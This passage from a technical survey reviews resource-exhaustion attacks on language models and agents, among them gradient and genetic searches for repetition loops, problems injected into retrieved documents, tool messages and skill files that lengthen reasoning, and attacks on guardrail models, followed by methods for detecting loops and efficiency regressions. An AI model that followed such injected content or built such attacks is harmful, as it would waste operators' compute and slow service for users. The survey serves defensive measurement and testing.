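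The cap was 16,384 tokens and the temperature was 0.6. On GSM8K, the average output of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers grew from 424 tokens to 13,346, a factor of 31.5. This is the paper's headline result and by far the largest of nine on three sets of mathematics problems. The median factor is 7.5, and the smallest, on the larger QwQ-32B, is 1.7.

Many of these outputs probably ended before reaching the length cap. A model that reaches the cap in the middle of its reasoning usually gives no answer, but in the headline case the model still answered 70.4% of the problems correctly, down from 99.4%, with outputs that filled 81% of the available space on average.

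Other outputs did loop. Miao and colleagues ran a simulated service that blocked any account after it produced three repetitive outputs. They called an output repetitive if more than half of its four-token sequences were repeats, or if it compressed to less than a tenth of its original size. Under a version of the attack that needs no gradients, this rule cut the average number of requests in progress from 17.4 to 9.1, compared with 2.2 without an attack. A good share of the outputs must therefore have been repetitive for the rule to have this effect.

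The paper also proves that a low loss implies a long expected output. But the proof assumes that the attention and uncertainty terms limit the end token's probability at every step, and that assumption is what needs evidence.

### Finding loops with random tokens

A tester can also find loops without gradients. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Loop*, gave random tokens to Llama-2-7B-chat at a temperature of 0. They capped outputs at 2,000 tokens because 99.7% of the answers in ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, are shorter. With eight random tokens per input, they needed 390 attempts on average to find an input whose output reached the cap. They read these outputs, and all of them were loops, some with small variations such as a new table name in each repetition.

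To find loops faster, they built a genetic search that evolves 50 inputs of eight tokens over 20 rounds. It scores each input by the self-similarity of the output:

*S* = average of *P*ᵢ · *P*ⱼ over all pairs of output positions *i* < *j*

*P*ᵢ is the list of next-token probabilities at position *i*. The product of two lists is large when the model gives the same token a high probability at both positions. A tester who sees only the text cannot calculate this score, although the paper calls the method black-box.

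| Model | Attempts per loop, genetic search | Attempts per loop, random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 10.1 | 20.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | 20.3 | 71.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 170.4 | 684.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 120.9 | 1,716.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 163.1 | 935.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 551.7 | None in 5,000 |
| GPT-4o | 1,136.8 | None in 5,000 |

The comparison favours the genetic search because the random inputs varied in length, while the search used the length that had worked best in the first experiment. On Llama-2-7B, random inputs of eight tokens needed 390 attempts, which reduces the search's advantage from a factor of 4.0 to 2.3. The paper reports overall averages of 272 attempts for the genetic search and 1,679 for random inputs, but it counts each failed random search as exactly 5,000 attempts, so the true average for random inputs is higher. The benefit of the genetic search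 is clearest on the two GPT models.

### Ordinary prompts

Users rarely enter eight random tokens, but the control groups in these studies give a rough idea of how often ordinary prompts run to the cap. Li and colleagues used 100 instructions from ShareGPT and a similar collection. For five of their 12 models, no instruction met their definition of success. The highest share was 4%, on Phi-4-mini with a cap of 1,024 tokens.

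An output of 1,024 tokens could be a long answer. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is more suspicious, because 2% of instructions met the definition with a cap of 4,096 tokens, when the average answer had only 353. Samantha's ordinary prompts also reached a cap of 4,096 in 2% of runs. These rates are very uncertain, since two cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. Reaching the cap also does not show whether the output was a loop.

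### Detecting a loop while it runs

The detector in *Breaking the Loop* records which of the model's neurons are active for each token and compares two tokens by the share of neurons in the same state. A token and its closest match agree on about 85% of neurons in ordinary outputs and above 95% in loops. The detector waits until an output has 400 tokens, a length that 78% of ShareGPT answers never reach. It then passes these similarity values to a small neural network, which determines whether generation stops.

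Yu and colleagues report that the loop detector had an accuracy of 95.24%, a false-alarm rate of 2.6% and an F1 score of 0.87 on six open models. The F1 score combines the share of loops caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If the three figures describe the same outputs, a little under a fifth of those outputs were loops, and the detector caught about 86% of the loops.

Loops are much rarer in normal use, which makes false alarms more of a problem. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests and 2,200 answers reach 400 tokens. If 100 of those long answers are loops, the detector would correctly stop about 86 and wrongly stop 55 others. If only 10 are loops, it would correctly stop 9 and wrongly stop 57. An operator could reduce the number of answers stopped by mistake by checking the text for repetition before acting on an alarm.

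Checks that look only at the output text also miss some loops. Li and colleagues stopped any output in which the same token appeared too many times in a row. On a Llama 3 model, this cut the success rate of one-token loops from 93% to 14%, but the rate for five-token loops fell only from 79% to 76%. Counting repeated four-token sequences, as Miao and colleagues did, would catch the five-token loops as well.

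### Temperature and repetition penalties

The next table shows the average length as a share of the cap, which is 1,024 tokens for Engorgio and LoopLLM and 16,384 for Chatter Attack.

| Method and model | Greedy | 0.1–0.2 | 0.6–0.7 | 1.0–1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engorgio, StableLM | – | 100% | 50% | – |
| Engorgio, ChatGLM | – | 96% | 80% | – |
| LoopLLM, GLM4-9B | 80% | 88% | 89% | 68% |
| LoopLLM, Mistral-7B | 75% | 81% | 86% | 63% |
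| Chatter Attack, R1-7B | 90% | 91% | 81% | 51% |

A higher temperature raises the probability of an unlikely end token, and random choices can also lead the model away from the text that kept it generating.

LoopLLM is the exception, since it does better with moderate sampling than with greedy decoding. Li and colleagues explain that greedy decoding picks a token outside the loop whenever that token is even slightly more probable, so the loop may never start. Sampling can start the loop, and reinforcement then keeps it going. Their success rates exaggerate the difference, because greedy decoding produces the same output in all 16 runs, while a prompt with only a 30% chance of reaching the cap in each sampled run has a 90% chance of reaching it at least three times. The average lengths in the table avoid this problem and still show a difference.

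A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, which makes a loop harder to sustain. Yu and colleagues write that loops remained easy to trigger "even with default repetition penalties enabled". But the default in Hugging Face's software is 1.0, which leaves all scores unchanged, so this may be only weak evidence about whether penalties work. Miao and colleagues also used 1.0, so their results do not show whether a higher penalty would help.

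A repetition penalty is less effective against a suppressed end token than against a loop, because the model can continue with new words. RL-GOAL, for example, produced very long outputs despite a small penalty. In a chat, the penalty can even make the end token less likely, if the program penalises tokens from earlier in the conversation and the chat format closes every turn with the end token.

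## Long reasoning traces and chains of tool calls

On hard questions, most of a reasoning model's output is its trace, the intermediate steps before the final answer. Efficiency degradation is harder to recognise in a long trace than in a repetition loop, because a 15,000-token trace may be the reason the answer is correct, while a loop of the same length is useless from the second repetition on.

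*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on three sets of ordinary questions. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, SimpleBench contains everyday reasoning puzzles, and AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition for school pupils. The table shows the average output length for six of the models, in tokens and including the reasoning trace.

| Model | SimpleQA | SimpleBench | AIME 2024 |
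|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (no trace) | 195 | 1,266 | 3,738 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 6,407 | 18,136 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,394 | 3,739 | 12,662 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 4,253 | 9,591 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 1,505 | 2,222 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 2,411 | 11,534 |

DeepSeek-V3, which does not write a reasoning trace, produces 19 times as many tokens for a competition problem as for a factual question. The ratio for DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, is only slightly higher at 23. But the difference in length between the two kinds of answer grows from about 3,500 tokens to 17,300, so a single query to R1 can take up far more of a server's time.

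The same question can also produce traces of very different lengths. Liu and colleagues ran every prompt three times. For MiniMax-M2 on SimpleBench, the longest and shortest runs of a question differed by about 17,500 tokens on average, while the average output was 11,256 tokens. A tester who runs each question only once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the input.

Unlike a loop, a long trace contains few obvious signs of waste. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the first 2,000 tokens of Qwen3-32B's outputs and flag those that looked like the result of an attack. It flagged 1.3% of the outputs from their attack prompts and 1.1% of those for AIME problems.

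### Estimating excess reasoning

Excess reasoning is the tokens a model generates beyond those it needs to answer correctly. If a trace has *n* tokens and the model could have answered correctly after the first *k*, the excess share is (*n* − *k*)/*n*. Finding *k* requires an experiment.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) estimates overthinking by cutting reasoning traces short. The study sampled 16 traces per question from six open models, including GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen3 models, and had the model answer 16 times from each of several positions in the trace. The traces averaged 8,281 tokens. The study derived a reference position from these early answers, and on average 64.3% of a trace came after it. This share ranged from 41.1% to 74.4% across the models.

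A service could not save all of those tokens. The researchers located the reference position by sampling many answers along a finished trace, which a server does not have while the model is still writing. Some of the later tokens check an answer that is already correct, but the same check might correct a mistake on another question. If the model never reaches a correct answer, *k* does not exist, and the definition cannot separate useful from excess tokens.

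For this reason, a test suite also needs questions that require a long trace. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) tests for both too much and too little reasoning, and counts the tokens between the markers around each model's trace. The part on too little reasoning has 550 generated questions from 11 kinds of reasoning task and 60 problems from mathematics competitions. This part is designed on the assumption that a small reasoning model does better on such tasks than a much larger model without a trace. If a new setting shortens traces on easy questions but lowers accuracy on this part, it has removed reasoning that the model needed.

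### Missing premises and invitations to write at length

When a question lacks a necessary fact, a correct response can be short because it only has to say that the question can't be answered. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models write two to four times as many tokens for such questions as for complete ones. In many traces, the model mentions the missing fact early, then repeatedly returns to the question and guesses what the user meant. Models that don't produce reasoning traces gave short responses and usually pointed out the missing fact, so explaining the problem doesn't require the extra length.

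False premises in a question can also make answers longer. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) reports that answers to flawed questions were 3.90 times as long as answers to normal ones for OpenAI's o3-mini, and 2.71 times as long for DeepSeek-R1. With an instruction in the prompt to check the premises, o3-mini's ratio was still 3.11.

Newer results vary more between models. *Inducing Overthink* includes missing-premise questions as a control for its genetic search, on three sets of mathematics problems that run from simple arithmetic stories (SVAMP) through GSM8K to competition level (MATH). Dividing its average output lengths by those for the complete questions gives these factors:

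| Model | SVAMP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 9.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

On the two easier sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote less when a premise was missing, which is the desirable behaviour. DeepSeek-R1's factors are far higher than the other models', partly because its ordinary outputs are short. It averaged 355 tokens on MATH, compared with 3,618 for Qwen3-Thinking and 2,889 for Gemini. The count of 355 may leave out part of the trace, because Liu and colleagues measured more than twice as many tokens for DeepSeek-R1 on short factual questions.

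Plain requests can also produce long outputs. *BenchOverflow* (2026) groups such requests into nine strategies, such as asking for a fixed length, a long list or an explanation of every step. It has more than 300 prompts per strategy and tests nine open and commercial models. Adding a general reminder to be concise before the prompt reduced the number of excessive outputs from all nine models.

These prompts need a different standard from missing-premise questions. A user who asks for 500 items wants a long answer, so a reminder that cuts it to 50 makes the answer worse. The same reminder removes waste when the user asked for a short explanation and received a long one. A tester therefore has to decide what a sufficient answer would contain before comparing lengths.

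### A 48-hour load test

In *Latency, Reasoning, and Hallucination*, Gavrilas and Morogan (2026) tested three open models on a long series of confusing questions, such as how best to fix a crack in a rainbow. They ran each model for 48 hours on a workstation with an Nvidia GB10 processor and planned to send every question 500 times, with a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed.

| Model | Requests completed | Errors removed | Average time per request if run one at a time |
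|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20B | 3,518 | 61 | 49 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 5,341 | 37 | 32 s |
| Qwen2.5, 32B (no trace) | 11,780 | 0 | 15 s |

The last column divides 48 hours by the number of requests. Most response times were 15 to 30 seconds for Qwen2.5 and 45 to 75 for DeepSeek-R1, while those for gpt-oss ranged from under 5 to about 170. (The published table gives these in milliseconds, which the request counts rule out.)

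The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 is the most informative because this version of DeepSeek-R1 is a Qwen2.5 model with further training, so both should need about the same time per token. DeepSeek-R1 was slower, probably because it generated a long reasoning trace that Gavrilas and Morogan did not count as part of the answer. They attribute the delay to its "more complex reasoning mechanism" and not to response length, since its answers were not much longer, but a reasoning model does the same work at each decoding step as a non-reasoning model of the same size. Token counts would have shown whether a long trace caused the delay.

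The test is also much smaller than the request counts suggest. If the script sent all 500 copies of one question before moving on to the next, gpt-oss received about 7 different questions, DeepSeek-R1 about 11 and Qwen2.5 about 24. With a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed, the copies should produce nearly identical outputs, so repeating a question mostly measures variation in the machine's speed.

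The published figures do not fully agree either. According to the text, DeepSeek-R1 completed the fewest requests, but in the table gpt-oss did. At 45 seconds or more per request, DeepSeek-R1 could have completed at most 3,840 requests in 48 hours, unless they overlapped. The test supports the broad conclusion that the two reasoning models took longer on confusing questions, but not a precise ranking.

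### Hidden reasoning in OverThink

Many applications add retrieved documents to the user's question, and text in those documents can lengthen the reasoning trace. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed an unrelated, laborious problem in the document and left the question unchanged. They used questions from FreshQA, which are about facts that may change and came with about 7,000 tokens of web text, and from SQuAD, which are about short Wikipedia passages. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens with and without the added problem for seven of the nine models.

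| Model | FreshQA | Factor | SQuAD | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 | 13 | 160 → 7,440 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 | 13 | 160 → 6,120 | 39 |
| o3-mini | 560 → 2,180 | 4 | 140 → 4,900 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 | 6 | 150 → 2,940 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 | 6 | 220 → 4,450 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 | 5 | 140 → 2,870 | 20 |
| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 | 3 | 260 → 3,490 | 13 |

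The headline 46-fold increase in reasoning tokens was for o1 on SQuAD. On FreshQA, o1 ended at nearly the same number of tokens, but the increase was only 13-fold because its ordinary traces were longer. The extra problem added about 6,600 to 7,300 tokens regardless of the question, so the number of added tokens describes the damage from this kind of input better than the factor does.

The visible answers barely changed. On FreshQA, o1's answers were about 70 tokens long both times, and its accuracy rose from 91% to 95%. Gu and colleagues warn that monitoring only answer quality can miss such slowdowns. Many services also hide the reasoning trace, so a tester who counts only the visible text would miss this slowdown too.

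A later revision of the study adds newer models and concludes that they are more vulnerable than older ones. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens under the attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. For OpenAI's models, the trend depends on the dataset. GPT-5 wrote more than o3-mini on FreshQA but 40% less on SQuAD.

*ExtendAttack* (2025) reports that OverThink had little effect on o3 and o3-mini, which seems to conflict with the factor of 35 in the table. It suggests that these models recognise the added problem by its fixed wording and ignore it. The choice of tasks could also explain much of the difference, because *ExtendAttack* used mathematics and coding benchmarks, where ordinary traces are long. An extra 3,000 tokens would multiply a 140-token trace by 22 but a 6,000-token trace by only 1.5. The ExtendAttack method makes the model do unnecessary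 work on the user's own question, with a more moderate increase in length and little loss of accuracy.

### Why 286.7 is not an amplification factor

Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short puzzles that lead to long reasoning traces. They report that these puzzles produce 6 to 7 times as many tokens as ordinary queries. Prompts of about 60 tokens led to outputs of 17,096 tokens on average, an "amplification ratio" (output length divided by prompt length) of 286.7.

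This ratio is not an amplification factor, because it doesn't compare the results with those for ordinary inputs. Dividing by prompt length makes any short question look computationally demanding. A 10-token question with a normal 500-token answer has a ratio of 50, and the unmodified AIME problems reach 96.6. Halving a prompt's length doubles the ratio, although the server does almost the same work.

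The ratio even ranks the study's own methods in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues trained three versions with different limits on prompt length. The version with the longest average output, 18,759 tokens, has a ratio of only 103.7 because its prompts are three times as long. A similar ratio is useful in network security, where an attacker with little bandwidth wants small requests to trigger large replies. For a language model, though, a few hundred prompt tokens matter little next to thousands of output tokens.

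The factor of 6 to 7 compares outputs with outputs, but its baseline is the mean of SimpleQA and SimpleBench. The next table compares the outputs of the same 18,759-token version with those for each set of ordinary questions separately.

| Model | Output, ReasoningBomb | Relative to SimpleQA | Relative to SimpleBench | Relative to AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21,538 | 27.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
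| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24,701 | 61.6 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 6,783 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 21,646 | 27.7 | 9.0 | 1.9 |
| Average of ten models | 18,759 | 16.2 | 4.4 | 1.6 |

Since the prompts are puzzles, the closest comparison is with hard problems such as those in AIME. The puzzles led to outputs that were on average 1.6 times as long as those for AIME, though on Kimi-K2 they were shorter. An operator whose users mostly ask factual questions would care more about the factor of 16.2.

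The puzzles also need to be the main task to lengthen reasoning substantially. ReasoningBomb lengthened o1's reasoning by only about 10 to 20% when Kumar and colleagues used it as a baseline in their retrieval experiment.

### The genetic search and ThinkTrap

*Inducing Overthink*, published in May 2026, uses a genetic search to rearrange mathematics problems so that their premises and questions no longer fit together. The largest increase in output length it reports, 26.1-fold, is DeepSeek-R1's longest output on the rearranged MATH problems (12,206 tokens) divided by its longest on the ordinary ones (467). The paper's summary table compares this with a 3.2-fold increase for missing-premise questions. On the same model, dataset and measure, however, missing-premise questions produce a 14.5-fold increase, so the search's increase is less than twice that from leaving out a premise.

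Average output lengths across the four models and three datasets grew by factors of 1.3 to 24.8, with a median of 4.8. The baselines are unstable. DeepSeek-R1's ordinary output on SVAMP averages 202 tokens in the main results but 685 in a later experiment. Using the second figure would reduce the growth factor for that model and dataset from 17.8 to 5.2. Each search used a pool of only ten problems, which may account for some of this instability.

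The search still found a real weakness. Problems it evolved on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, also lengthened the four larger models' SVAMP outputs by factors of 2.3 to 8.1.

In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for prompts that lengthen the output of commercial GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models, but measured the effect on service using their own server, which had 16 Ascend processors. Five requests per minute increased response times up to 100-fold and cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal. These figures depend on the server's capacity and its other traffic, so they are not comparable with increases in tokens per answer. They also don't show that the same number of requests would slow a large commercial service, which can spread requests over many more processors.

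### From one answer to a whole task

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task step by step, and it may call the model dozens of times for one request. Between calls, it searches, runs code or uses other tools, and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The whole task can therefore take a great deal of computation even when every answer stays well below its output cap.

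Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, and each call produces 200 output tokens and adds 800 tokens of tool results. If the agent resends the whole history each time, 5 calls use 1,000 output tokens and 20,000 input tokens. With 50 calls, the output grows tenfold to 10,000 tokens, but the input grows 66-fold to 1,325,000. A server that keeps the earlier text in its key-value cache has to process only about 51,000 of those input tokens. Because each call produces only 200 output tokens, none comes near an output cap of 1,024, and the cap-hit rate stays at zero.

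#### Tools

Text from a tool can lengthen the chain of calls. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) studies manipulated messages from a tool server and reports that they increase output tokens over the whole task by up to 658 times. It counts output tokens on the grounds that they account for most of the fees and computation, though input tokens also grow. In the example above, counting only output tokens would miss most of the growth on a server without a cache.

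The figure of 658 is a maximum, and it applies only to tasks in which the agent would have called the tool anyway. Suppose 2% of an operator's tasks use a tool, and all tasks normally cost the same. If the cost of the tasks that use the tool rises a hundredfold, the average cost over all tasks roughly triples. A tester therefore can't work out the effect on a service without knowing how often its agents use each tool.

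#### Retrieved files

Kumar and colleagues also tested three coding agents with altered project files. The largest effects came from skill files, which contain instructions for a particular kind of job. All the agents still passed every unit test.

| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens | Factor | Other output tokens | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 → 795 | 4.3 | 2,657 → 9,929 | 3.7 |
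| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 → 622 | 2.8 | 2,495 → 10,545 | 4.2 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 → 9,175 | 12.7 | 182 → 389 | 2.1 |

(The study's abstract gives a maximum of 17, but its table and conclusion give 12.7.)

The total number of added tokens is similar for all three agents, at about 7,900, 8,400 and 8,700. OpenCode added them mostly inside its reasoning trace, while Codex and Claude Code added them mostly outside it, by writing additional files. OpenCode therefore looks by far the most vulnerable when only reasoning tokens are counted. With an altered README file, Claude Code's reasoning rose by a factor of only 1.4, which Kumar and colleagues call negligible, but its other output rose by a factor of 2.6.

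#### Guardrail models

Many agents use a second model, a guardrail, to check each proposed action before the agent carries it out. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulated content made guardrails built on eight different models write 13 to 63 times as many tokens, and raised latency in complete agent systems by up to 148 times. The agent has to wait for the guardrail's verdict, so the delay can recur at every action. If a guardrail normally writes 300 tokens per check and the agent takes 20 actions, a 13-fold increase on every check adds 72,000 tokens to the task, none of which appear in the agent's own output.

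### What to log across turns

To compare whole tasks, a tester needs one record that links every model call, tool call and guardrail check to the request that caused it. The record should contain:

- for each model call, the model version, settings and output cap, the cached and uncached input tokens, the reasoning tokens, the other output tokens and the reason the output ended
- for each tool call, the tool's name, the size of its result, its running time and any retries
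- for each retrieved document or tool description, a saved copy or a fingerprint of the exact text
- for each guardrail check, its tokens, waiting time and verdict
- for the whole task, the elapsed time, the number of calls and whether the result was correct.

The saved texts let a tester repeat a task with the same documents. Without them, the tester could mistake a change in a web page for a slowdown in the model. The tester can also replace one document at a time to find the one that lengthens the task.

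Testers should record reasoning tokens separately from other output. In Liu and colleagues' tests, AutoDoS prompts produced 11,585 output tokens on average, but only 1,187 reasoning tokens on the models that write a trace. Some services include reasoning tokens in the reported output count and others don't, so the tester should check this before adding the two. If a service does not report reasoning tokens, a long response time with a short visible answer may indicate a hidden trace, though queueing can have the same effect.

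The final total should weight uncached input, cached input and output tokens by their measured time, energy or price. Elapsed time should be measured separately because some calls run in parallel, so adding their durations would overstate the wait.

The token total should also include tokens used on failed tasks. Suppose an agent uses one million tokens on 100 tasks and completes 80, while a modified version uses 800,000 and completes 50. The modified version uses fewer tokens per attempt (8,000 against 10,000) but more per completed task (16,000 against 12,500).

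## Detecting a regression between two versions

A service can also slow down while its users keep sending the same prompts. After the developer releases a new model, compresses the old one, changes a default setting or updates the serving software, answers may take more tokens, time or energy than before, which is called an efficiency regression. To detect one, a tester runs the same inputs on both versions and compares the tokens, time or energy each uses.

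### Running both versions

The comparison works best if only the version changes:

1. Choose the prompts, mostly from real traffic, and save their exact text, including any system prompt and retrieved documents.
2. Use the same hardware, number of simultaneous requests, decoding settings and output cap for both versions. If the release itself changes a default, test the new version with both the old and the new value.
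3. Record the exact version of the model, the tokenizer and the serving software.
4. Run every prompt on both versions, several times if the model samples its output. Alternate between the versions, so that a slow hour on the machine affects both.
5. Compare the results prompt by prompt.

The tester should also compare the old version with itself, because any difference in that test is noise.

A tester who changes the prompts or the processor between two runs could easily mistake the effect for a change in the software. In *Towards Coarse-to-Fine Evaluation of Inference Efficiency for Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and colleagues compared five programs for running language models on prompt sets with known ranges of input and output length. With Llama 2 7B and short prompts on an Nvidia A100, Hugging Face's Transformers library took 5 times as long as vLLM when the answers were short and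 27 times as long when they were long. On an RTX 3090, it took 8 times as long for short prompts with long answers.

*Findings of the Third Workshop on Neural Generation and Translation* (Hayashi, Oda and colleagues, 2019) describes how a 2019 contest in efficient translation kept conditions equal. Each team submitted its system in a container, a package that includes all the software the system needs. The organisers ran the containers on identical cloud machines and timed them from outside. They also timed the translation of an empty file and subtracted the result to exclude the time for loading the model.

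Several measures together can narrow down the cause of a regression:

| Measure | Likely causes if it rises |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | New tokenizer, longer system prompt |
| Output tokens, including reasoning | Compression of the model, new reasoning defaults, changed training |
| Time to first token | Slower prefill, cache misses, queueing |
| Time per output token | Slower software or hardware, larger batches |
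| Energy per answer | Any of the above, or higher power draw |
| Cap-hit rate | Wrong end token, repetition loops |

The tester also needs to check whether the answers are correct, since a version can save tokens by giving worse answers.

### Splitting a change in latency

Suppose the old version generates 200 tokens per answer at 20 milliseconds per token, and the new version generates 320 at 15 milliseconds. The new version takes 0.75 times as long per token but generates 1.6 times as many tokens, so an answer takes 1.2 times as long, 4.8 seconds instead of 4.0.

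Splitting the extra 0.8 seconds is less straightforward. At the old speed, the 120 additional tokens cost 2.4 seconds, and the faster decoding then saves 1.6. At the new speed, the additional tokens cost 1.8 seconds and the saving is 1.0. Logarithms give the same split in either order:

ln 1.6 + ln 0.75 = 0.47 − 0.29 = 0.18 = ln 1.2

Some common measures hide this kind of regression. In the example, throughput rises by a third, from 50 to 67 tokens per second, while users wait longer. Average power can be misleading too. *EfficientLLM*, a benchmark submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, defines "average energy consumption" as average power in watts. If both versions drew the same power, they would get the same score, although the new one would use 20% more energy per answer.

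Time to first token is usually measured on the server, up to the first token of any kind, but it can also mean the wait until the user sees output. The two differ when a model hides its reasoning, because nothing appears until the reasoning trace is complete. With a trace of 2,000 tokens at 20 milliseconds each, the server measurement could be 0.3 seconds and the user's wait about 40 seconds.

*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which generating tokens faster did not shorten the time to answer. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so each decoding step fetches less data. With 4-bit weights, a widely used implementation produced 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second. But Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, took 292 seconds to answer a set of multi-step reasoning questions (BBH), compared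 with 285 at full precision. For both results to hold, the output must have grown by roughly 23 to 43%. The paper lists growth of 27.8% for a 4-bit method called GPTQ, which would fit that range.

The speed test behind the figure of 1.2 to 1.4 used prompts of 512 tokens and outputs of at most 128. Short outputs of a set length suit inference engine developers, who want to check whether each code change has slowed a decoding step. Such a test can't detect longer answers, because the tester sets the length. An engine's test suite therefore also needs runs that continue until the model produces an end-of-sequence token. No published evaluation appears to measure how many length regressions the performance tests of open engines such as vLLM catch.

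### Paired ratios and intervals

Prompts differ far more from one another than two versions usually do on the same prompt. The tester therefore calculates a log ratio for each prompt *i*:

*r*ᵢ = ln(new valueᵢ / old valueᵢ)

Exponentiating the average of these log ratios gives the typical ratio between the versions. A doubling and a halving cancel out in this average, whereas averaging their percentage changes (+100% and −50%) would give +25%. If the model samples its output, the tester first averages the logarithms over the repeated runs of each prompt.

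A bootstrap estimates how uncertain the result is. The program randomly draws prompts from the original set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size, then recalculates the average. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form a 95% confidence interval. The program should draw each prompt with all its runs, not single runs, because ten runs of one prompt provide little information about other prompts.

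The typical ratio can miss a rare, large increase. Suppose 100 prompts each produce 200 tokens, and one reaches the 8,192-token cap in the new version. The typical ratio is only 1.04, but the total token count rises by 40%. A tester therefore also needs the ratio of the totals, the cap-hit rate and the upper quantiles, such as the lengths that 10% and 1% of outputs exceed. Estimating the latter requires many prompts, since only about two of 200 outputs exceed it.

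Each additional measure raises the chance of a false alarm. With six independent measures at a 5% significance level, at least one would show a difference by chance in 26% of comparisons. Holm's method corrects for this. The tester sorts the six p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/6, the second with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

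A difference that is not statistically significant does not prove that the versions are equally efficient. A developer who accepts answers up to 5% longer can rule out a regression only if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of new to old answer length lies below 1.05. A measured ratio of 1.00 with an interval from 0.93 to 1.07 does not rule out an increase of more than 5%.

### How many prompts

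For paired log ratios with a standard deviation σ, a test at 5% significance detects a true ratio *R* with 80% probability if the number of prompts is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln *R*)²

With σ = 0.5, detecting a 10% shift takes 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.00908, or about 216 prompts. The number changes quickly with both quantities:

| Increase to detect | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
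| 5% | 297 | 824 | 3,297 |
| 10% | 78 | 216 | 864 |
| 20% | 21 | 59 | 236 |

σ depends on the model and the prompts, so the tester has to estimate it from a trial run. Repeated runs reduce the part of σ that comes from sampling, but not the part from real differences between prompts.

Rare failures require a much larger test. To detect a rise in the cap-hit rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each version needs about

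*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% takes 7.85 × 0.005974 / 0.000016, or about 2,900 prompts per version. The old version would produce about 3 capped outputs and the new one about 15. The formula is imprecise for such small counts, and a standard correction raises the requirement to about 3,400 prompts per version. A test with 216 prompts would be far too small, because a version with a rate of 0.5% would produce no capped outputs in a third of such tests.

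These formulas also help to judge published results. Lian and colleagues used 100 questions from most benchmarks and 30 from one. If σ were 0.5, a test with 100 questions would reliably detect only changes of 15% or more, so a 5% increase on a single benchmark could be noise.

### Change-point detection in production

Tests before a release cover only the prompts that the tester chose. A running service produces a series of measurements, such as the median output length per day. Change-point detection is a family of statistical methods for determining whether and when the level of such a series changed. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-documented use in software testing, at the database company MongoDB.

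MongoDB runs thousands of speed tests, most of them every 2 or 24 hours. Its earlier system raised an alarm when a result differed by more than 10% from the previous run, from a run a week earlier or from the last stable release. Most tests varied by less than 10% from run to run, but some varied by 20% or more, so the same threshold caused constant false alarms on noisy tests and missed small regressions on quiet ones. In five months, the system opened 2,393 tickets, and about 1 in 100 led to something useful.

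The replacement is an algorithm called E-Divisive means. It considers every position at which the series could split into an earlier part *X* with *n* values and a later part *Y* with *m* values, and calculates

*Q* = *mn*/(*m* + *n*) × (2 × average |*X*ᵢ − *Y*ⱼ| − average |*X*ᵢ − *X*ₖ| − average |*Y*ⱼ − *Y*ₖ|)

The first average covers all pairs with one value from each part, and the other two each cover the pairs within one part. *Q* is large if values differ much more between the two parts than within them.

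Suppose the median output length on eight days is 200, 202, 198, 200, 220, 222, 218 and 220 tokens. If the series is split in the middle, the average difference is 20 between days in different halves and 2 between days in the same half, so *Q* = 2 × (40 − 2 − 2) = 72. Splitting one day earlier or later gives a *Q* of only about 39, so the algorithm picks the middle.

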